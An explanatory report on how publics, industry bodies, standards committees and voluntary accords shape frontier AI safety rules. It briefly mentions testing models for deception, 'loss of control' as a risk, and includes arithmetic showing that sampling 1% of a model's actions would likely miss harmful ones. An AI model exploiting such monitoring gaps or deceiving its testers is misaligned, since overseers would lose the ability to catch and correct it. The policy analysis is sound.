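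Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, with one of the largest improvements on disability. Public input evidently didn't make the model worse, which had been a reasonable worry. The results are weaker evidence of whether the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely it followed its principles. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts.

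The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. According to the model card for Claude 3 (March 2024), the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026, Anthropic published an entirely new constitution. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist and leading advocate of citizens' assemblies on AI, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) that a small internal team wrote the new constitution with input from some outside experts and from Claude, but not from the public.

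The moderation rules also limited what the public could decide. Moderators removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity, because a new constitution couldn't give a model the means to do so. They also removed one that would have kept AI from people with criminal records. These limits were sensible in an experiment on training, but they meant that participants could make rules for Claude's answers but not for Anthropic's conduct, such as which dangers it tests for or when it must hold a model back.

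### Exercises at OpenAI and Meta

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), one of the funded projects, addressed who should make decisions about frontier AI and under what oversight. This was closer to the subject of company safety rules than anything Anthropic asked. But OpenAI had not committed to following any of the results. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

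OpenAI's next exercise had a more direct effect. In August 2025 the company published the results of asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ. It compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two largely matched, and OpenAI changed some passages of the Model Spec where they didn't. OpenAI's staff decided which differences justified a change, so this is still consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

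Meta has used more deliberation than either company. In 2022 it ran a forum on bullying in virtual reality with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part. In Stanford's method, the deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Two further forums, in 2023 and 2024, dealt with generative AI, including whether chatbots should disclose to users what they are and how long companies should keep data. Each had more than 1,000 participants, according to Landemore. In 2025 the Stanford lab also began a joint forum with several companies, including Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, on AI agents that carry out tasks for their users.

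These forums show that thousands of people in many countries can discuss a technical subject online. But a deliberative poll produces a set of percentages rather than a joint recommendation, and the company decides how to interpret them. Groves and colleagues note that one adviser to the 2022 forum thought Meta could have given participants more power.

Anthropic has since reached far more people. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within one week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The number of participants is no longer the obstacle, but all of them were users, so the interviews left out people who are affected by an AI system without using it. And because the questions were about people's uses and hopes, Anthropic is free to draw its own conclusions about rules.

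### Why the work stalls inside companies

Interviews by Groves and colleagues with company staff help explain why so many of these exercises happened only once and led to little. Participation takes time and money, and managers judge staff on other things. The people who run it often work in ethics teams, separate from the researchers and product teams who would have to use the results. Ethics teams are also easy to cut. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023.

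Secrecy limits who can take part. One practitioner described bringing in outside specialists under non-disclosure agreements that made whatever they worked on the company's intellectual property. Such agreements are poorly suited to public input because participants can't tell the public what they advised. Companies also tended to consult late, when they wanted quick feedback on an existing product, and one outside expert called what consultation there was "window dressing".

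Staff disagreed about whether participation serves the company's interests. Some thought it would lead to better products and more profit, and several said this argument was the most likely to persuade management to fund it. That argument is a weak basis for safety rules, because a public that wanted a lower risk limit might prevent a profitable release.

General-purpose models also make it harder to decide whom to consult. If a hospital plans to use AI to sort patients, it is fairly clear whom to ask. A model that can write code, give medical advice and help with chemistry has no obvious group of affected people, and some practitioners doubted that participation suited such models at all. This objection is stronger for a model's everyday behaviour than for catastrophic risk. Nearly everyone would be exposed to a pandemic, so choosing participants by lottery from the whole population is a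 sensible place to start.

The interviews predate the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises, but later events fit the staff's account fairly well. The team that ran the Anthropic exercise wasn't sure it could have trained the models without working closely with the original developers of the method, and neither company has handed over a decision about safety thresholds. Most of the obstacles arise because the company controls the budget, the timing and the subject, which is a reason to have someone else convene the process.

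### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company's systems, similar to what an employee has. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Eleven days later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued that such agreement isn't enough to slow anyone down, because the race between the United States and China gives each company an excuse to keep racing the others. They proposed a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world and independent of both developers and governments.

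The argument depends on what kind of game the racers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so only force or a penalty can stop them. Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag, enough to feed them for days, only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. The hunters all prefer the stag, but they go after hares when they fear that someone else will.

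The illustrative numbers below show the choice facing one developer with a single rival. Higher numbers are better for that developer.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 3 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so the developer should slow down if p is above 75%. A developer that puts the chance at 60% will race, although both would be better off if both slowed down. If there are four rivals who decide independently, and a slowdown works only if all of them join, each would have to be about 93% likely to slow down. Modest doubts about each company can therefore be enough to keep all of them racing.

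In a stag hunt, reassurance can therefore work where force is unavailable. Landemore and Tang say reassurance requires verification, so that each side can see what the others are doing, and a witness every side believes. The promised evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the companies would hire them, and they would judge models against the companies' own thresholds, so their findings are unlikely to convince a competitor, let alone a foreign government. A global assembly would be independent of both sides.

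The weak point is the payoff of 3 in the bottom left of the table. If a developer thought that racing while its rival slowed down was worth 5, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and proof that the rival had slowed down would only make racing more attractive. Landemore and Tang reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Anyone who thinks that is unlikely will value a lead more highly, and some of the people in charge appear to do so. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. It also quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, as saying "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for superintelligence. But more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international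 slowdown. The stag hunt may fit many researchers' view of the race better than the White House's.

### Who would convene it, and who would obey

Landemore had proposed a way to organise global participation a month earlier, in her August essay. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft within months. People from many countries would then discuss the draft online. Local and national assemblies would follow, and then a global assembly, with the United Nations as its natural convener.

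The companies would then run the first stage of a process meant to constrain them. Landemore acknowledges the drawbacks. Chatbot users don't represent humanity, and when *The Economist* compared 25 models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, it found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A summary written by such models could present one culture's view as everyone's. She argues that a fast, flawed draft is better than nothing, and that slower human deliberation can correct it if there is time. The risk is that there won't be time, and that a text drafted by the companies' models will be treated as the world's view.

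A UN assembly would have more standing, but if its 100 members were drawn in proportion to population, about four would be American and 17 Chinese. The American government could easily dismiss a body that gave so few seats to the country hosting most of the leading developers. It might also doubt that members from China could speak freely. Equal shares for the two countries would address the first objection but leave people elsewhere with less representation. In a conversation with an OpenAI co-founder, Tang pointed out that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave nearly everyone on Earth uninvited, so other people would need their own ways to contribute.

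Landemore compares the result's authority to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which has gained influence over decades. She adds that countries and companies that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to chips. Those penalties would need the agreement of the governments that control the chips. A norm that takes decades to gain influence is also poorly suited to a proposal about the pace of development in the next few years.

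*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for citizens' assemblies on AI. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a permanent global assembly, then in preparation, that would start with climate change. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes further and combines a Global AI Assembly with public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies. Because shareholders can vote on what a company does, these stakes would give the public a form of control that a declaration lacks, if the money or legal means to acquire them could be found.

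Organisers have tried a global assembly once, on climate change. The 2021 Global Assembly presented a People's Declaration at the UN climate conference that November. Its members ratified the final text by majority vote on 18 December, about a month after the conference closed. One lesson the Carnegie Endowment (2023) drew from the assembly was that institutions won't carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure, for instance from the media and social movements.

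The Citizens' Track on AI, a current campaign, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all member states. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body that published the interviews with company staff, and groups from Uganda, India and Latin America. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, is its interim secretariat. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, published recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of that month, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

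This plan is more modest than Landemore and Tang's, and parts of it can go ahead without anyone's permission. It could also use existing assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed, among several options, an expert body that would pay them to take up questions about AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate change could consider AI's effect on the environment.

The Dialogue's own limits restrict what the campaign can achieve. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the first round ended with a two-day session in Geneva in July and an 18-page summary by its co-chairs. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to work towards "common understandings" on priorities. Even if the Citizens' Track fully succeeded, assemblies would be advising governments that are still looking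 for things to agree on, and no developer would have to change a threshold as a result.

### Speed and secret evidence

The French climate convention took nearly nine months. An assembly that slow could not keep up with safety policies revised as often as Anthropic's. If it had to approve each model, it would either delay releases for most of a year or approve them without careful review.

Citizens' assemblies are slow, but this matters less for decisions that should last. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It considers them badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which needs specialists and quick answers. For emergencies, the essay proposes that an assembly set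 the limits of official action in advance, so that a regulator can act within hours. For example, members could decide that a regulator may suspend a model for 30 days on preliminary evidence but needs a public hearing to extend the suspension.

A permanent body would shorten the wait further. Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking region has had a standing citizens' council that chooses topics for new assemblies and follows up on what politicians do with the results. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation could usefully slow decisions, just enough for them to gain legitimacy and take account of safety. A developer will find that unpersuasive unless its competitors have to wait too.

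Secret evidence is harder to handle. To judge whether a company kept within a risk limit, members might need to know how a model could help someone make a pathogen, or which safeguard failed. A hundred people chosen by lottery can't all keep such details secret, and vetting them in advance would make the group less representative, since people with foreign relatives or old convictions would fail more often. Members can choose the limit using only an estimate of the risk and its uncertainty. A few vetted reviewers could then check compliance and report whether the company had stayed within the limit, how confident they were, and what they had been unable to see. If the assembly appointed these reviewers from candidates with no financial ties to developers, members would still have to take technical findings on trust, but from independent reviewers rather than the company under review.

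## Who writes the detailed rules: industry bodies, codes and standards committees

Once someone has set a risk limit, someone else has to specify which tests to run, how many times to run them, and who is qualified to do so. These details often determine what a general duty requires. Suppose a law requires developers to test whether a model will help a novice make a pathogen, and suppose the model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts. If the testers make ten attempts, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that they will see nothing dangerous. If they make 100, the chance is below 1%. Under the same law, whoever chooses the number of attempts therefore largely decides whether the model passes.

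What happens after a test also depends on the details of the rules. According to Khan's (2026) provision-by-provision reading in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would require a test, but the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead anyway after a deadline.

The detailed rules are sometimes secret. A US executive order from the same month asks participating developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days, but it doesn't publicly define the term. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a classified benchmark decides which models are covered, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and makes the final decision. Outsiders can't see the threshold, so they can't argue that it is too high.

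Three efforts to write detailed rules differ in how much outsiders can take part. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI in the United States. The European Commission organised the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing technical standards, mainly for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. The table also includes FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, because the three companies are using it as the model for their authority.

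| | FINRA | Planned Authority | EU code | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US brokerage firms | Not settled | None; companies choose whether to sign | National standards bodies |
| Funding | Industry | Industry | Mostly public | Participants, national bodies and some EU money |
| Who approves a rule | FINRA's board, then a federal regulator | Not announced | Independent chairs wrote it; the Commission and member states assessed it | National bodies, by weighted vote |
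| Publication of drafts | Before the regulator decides | Not announced | Three public drafts | Usually one public draft, late in the process |
| Enforcement | FINRA and the regulator | Not announced | The Commission, under the EU's AI Act | None of its own; regulators enforce the law behind the standards |

### From Hassabis's essay to a private Authority

The American plan began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis proposed a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, to be tested for attempts to deceive and for dangerous abilities in areas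 such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first ones, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

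Hassabis wants independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, and mentions no seats for workers, affected people or the general public. He calls on "every part of society" to help answer questions about values, meaning and the economy after artificial general intelligence. But choosing which dangers to test for and what counts as a pass also involves values, and he leaves those choices to the technical body.

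The proposal quickly gained support. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called it thoughtful. Hassabis told Axios that talks with the White House were going well and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

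Other companies objected. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order that would have created a version with federal oversight then failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

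OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

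According to 李's summary of the report for a Chinese financial news site, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the plan gives the Authority four main tasks: supporting outside testing before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. The working group had not agreed whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

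People under discussion for the leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation. The organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. These people would bring political experience and technical knowledge, but none would formally represent the public.

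The three companies already belong to an industry body with similar aims, the Frontier Model Forum. They founded it with Microsoft in 2023 to advance safety research and develop evaluations and best practices, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Every major American developer except xAI has joined, according to Lawfare, but membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal power or government supervisor. As far as anyone has announced, the Authority would have neither. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

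### What the Securities and Exchange Commission adds to FINRA

FINRA writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms, and can fine or expel them. A brokerage can hardly do business without belonging to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees FINRA.

Suppose FINRA wants to change what brokers must tell customers about risky investments. Its staff draft a rule, and its board approves it. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which normally publishes it, invites public comments, and approves or rejects it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If FINRA doesn't enforce a rule, the SEC can act directly against the firm that broke it and penalise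 FINRA too.

Public comment is a legal right in this system. The statute in govinfo's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires the SEC to invite the views of interested persons even on whether to register such an organization. This is only consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but no one has promised as much for the Authority.

FINRA's board is a less encouraging example of public participation. According to FINRA, it has 10 seats for the industry, 11 for "public" governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors must be independent of the industry, with no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory body, but they don't have to represent investors or consult anyone. An AI body with the same rules could fill its public seats with retired officials and professors.

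The SEC gained this control gradually. Congress gave it reserve powers over stock exchanges in 1934, and its chairman William O. Douglas compared them to a shotgun kept behind the door, which the government hoped never to use. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review rules and discipline, and to write rules of its own. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, takes this history as a warning that a private regulator with real power will gradually turn into a federal one. The same history can also be read as a warning about the Authority, which would start with even less supervision than the exchanges had in 1934.

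Supervision takes time. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide on a proposed rule but can take up to 240 days in a contested case. In 2026 Anthropic was revising its safety policy faster than that. A regulator could let minor changes take effect immediately, as the SEC does for some kinds of rule, and reserve the full procedure for changes that weaken a safeguard.

### Shared tests, and who might suffer from them

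The first argument for an industry body is expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. Company engineers also know which tests are already too easy and which safeguards fail in practice, and an industry body could act on that knowledge within weeks.

Shared tests would help outsiders too, by letting them compare models. If each developer chooses its own test for dangerous biology, nobody can tell whether one model is safer than another or was just given easier questions. The Authority could also make vague promises precise, for example through a shared standard that specifies how many days outside testers get and what access they need.

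The main objection is that no one could make the companies comply. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the Authority has no equivalent. If the Authority found before a release that Google had skipped a required test, Google could ignore the finding, or leave the Authority and sell the model anyway. By contrast, a brokerage that left FINRA would give up most of its business. Thomas adds that without outside pressure, a self-regulatory body's best strategy is to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop.

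Industry funding is a further problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the credit-rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds. It suggests that developers should pay for shared testing equipment, but that only money from outside the industry should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". It also warns that the public wouldn't trust a body that measures what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. This is a good reason to give outsiders a say in which tests are used, even if specialists design each one.

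Safety rules can also keep out competitors. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the leading fire-safety code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that a steel company could be liable under antitrust law. The case is difficult for both sides of the argument about participation, because incumbents used a safety rule against a rival by packing an open meeting. Reserved seats would have made this harder.

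In AI, small companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download and change, are likely to lose out. According to 李, Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to face the Authority's first evaluations, though they could later if their models reached its thresholds. The founders' competitors might therefore have to meet a standard that the founders wrote without them. For this reason, Thomas would let a government supervisor set the membership threshold, and suggests starting with any developer whose model took at least 10^26 calculations to train.

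Each of the main alternatives moves some of the power to government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set the standards, with input from industry and independent researchers, and never lower them below a level already reached. Frazier would let several specialised private bodies compete to develop tests, each overseen by an agency that knows the subject. Penalties and bans would be left to the government. Thomas wants one supervised body with a majority of independent board members. Civil society would help choose the first independent members, unless the law named them directly, but would have no guaranteed seats after that.

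Even without any of these reforms, the Authority could usefully publish its tests and the qualifications it expects of auditors. But if it set the risk limit, it would have the same conflict of interest as a single company.

### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Hassabis's proposal includes both a common test for dangerous abilities and an agreement to delay new models. A common test is usually easy to defend, because companies still compete on everything else. An agreement to delay models is much riskier, because it withholds products from customers.

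A good motive may not be enough to defend an agreement between competitors under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI developer that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing to build AI is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

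For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether companies' joint work on AI safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge those plans. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

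The companies can fairly complain, though, that they don't know what they may agree on. Austin describes the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, as close to a soft antitrust waiver, since it approves regular meetings on safety standards. But the president had threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, and the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the signatories. The administration could tolerate shared tests and still punish companies for jointly delaying development. A published letter listing what the companies may agree on would be safer for them and would show the public what they had agreed.

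### Three drafts and a thousand participants in Brussels

The EU code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Almost 1,000 people joined the opening session on 30 September 2024, including developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

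The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. After each one, participants sent written comments and attended online meetings, but they never voted, and the chairs decided what to change. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The Commission and the member states then judged it adequate.

Developers also met the chairs in their own workshops. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that civil society had much less opportunity to speak. In the large meetings, participants typed questions into an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops with the other participants, and justified the workshops by saying that developers would have to follow the code. That is a reasonable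 argument for asking developers what is feasible, but it doesn't explain why people who bear the risks should get less time with the people writing the rules.

The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every developer of an advanced model must assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional and kept four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to the Commission that narrowing an agreed law through a code was undemocratic.

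The change had a legal basis. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate against job applicants. The final code kept the four compulsory risks but also requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for others. Because the March draft was public, the critics were able to recover part of what they had lost. But the chairs published no further draft before July, so most participants could not comment on the last changes.

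The final text requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models. Developers are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. If few evaluators have the right skills, or the skilled ones are busy that month, a developer could follow the code and still release a model that no outsider has tested.

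Most leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### How a European standard gets written

A private committee has considerable influence over what the EU's AI Act means. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up the committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Commission asked the two organisations to write standards that spell out the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Once the Commission formally accepts a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

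Experts in working groups draft each standard and try to reach consensus. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The 34 national bodies vote on it, and normally vote again on the final text. To pass, a standard needs support from at least 55% of the bodies that vote, and its supporters must represent at least 65% of the population of the voting countries. For example, a standard backed by 20 of the 34 bodies would normally fail if the other 14 voted against it and represented 40% of the population.

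Civil society groups and trade unions have no vote at this stage. EU law supports European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, and these organisations can attend, comment and give formal opinions. Individual groups can also join a national committee and try to influence its country's vote. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and about 9% from civil society. Because the experts work by consensus, a persistent participant can have influence out of proportion to their group's share of participants, but only if they attend.

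Taking part in standards committees is expensive. Some national bodies, including Germany's DIN, charge many participants a fee, while Britain's BSI does not. Staff time costs more. If an expert costs an employer €80,000 a year and spends one day a week on a standard for three years, the employer spends €48,000, not including travel. Microsoft can easily afford that, but for a small charity it could be most of an employee's salary for a year.

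A small organisation can still influence a standard if it supplies someone to help write it. SaferAI, the non-profit whose researchers scored the companies' safety frameworks, employs a co-editor of JTC 21's risk management standard, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). The role gives one civil society expert more say over the wording than most companies have, but it depends on SaferAI being able to pay for that person's time.

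The work is well behind schedule. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. To meet it, they took the exceptional steps of allowing small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and allowing a standard that passed its enquiry vote to be published without a second vote. The first draft, on quality management, entered its public enquiry that month. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

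Speed is a reasonable aim, since companies need to know what to do before the duties apply. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison from Oxford University, found that existing international standards are often too abstract for frontier AI and too slow to change. But the second vote also let national bodies reject a text that had ignored the comments on the first. A consumer group that can afford to take part only during the public enquiry would now have to persuade a small drafting group to accept its changes, with no later vote in which to object.

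## Turning voluntary company commitments into legal duties

A technical standard protects people only if developers have to follow it. One can judge how far a commitment binds a company by asking what it promises, how precisely it is worded, who checks compliance, who may see the result, and what happens if the company breaks it.

In 2023, for example, a group of AI companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies said they would limit access to staff who need it and look out for insider threats. They didn't specify how many people could have access, or how skilled an attacker the defences should withstand. The White House had asked for the promise but set up no way to check it. Companies didn't have to show anyone what they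 had done, and faced no penalty for doing nothing.

### Eight promises from 2023

That was one of eight promises companies made to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's best existing one.

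In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had done each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Promise | Average score |
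|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Attack-test models (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for weights because the paper gives Palantir full marks in its table of scores but zero in its text. The 92% for labelling is inflated because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

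The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company with excellent security could have good reason not to disclose it. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, for example, but this information also helps them sell the models. Still, well over a year after most companies had signed, Wang and colleagues found so little evidence on some promises that the public could not tell whether they had been kept. They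 recommend that future commitments define what counts as success, suit each company's role, and come with a public progress report, for example after six months.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and six companies signed a new accord on 29 September 2026. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

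1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

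The third layer goes further than the commitments of 2023, when companies promised outside attack-testing of their models but did not promise audits of their own controls. However, each company chooses its controls, and a control can work as designed and still be inadequate. Suppose a company reviews a random 1% of its model's actions for signs of hacking. An auditor could confirm that it does so, but if the model took 50 harmful actions, the company would have only about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of reviewing any of them.

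On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The companies set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had examined a model.

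Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. A broken promise may still carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise to have adequate controls.

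The accord's defenders can fairly point out that Congress has passed nothing comparable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a positive step in many ways. Some signatories want more. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called it only "a start", and the accord's text allows for later laws.

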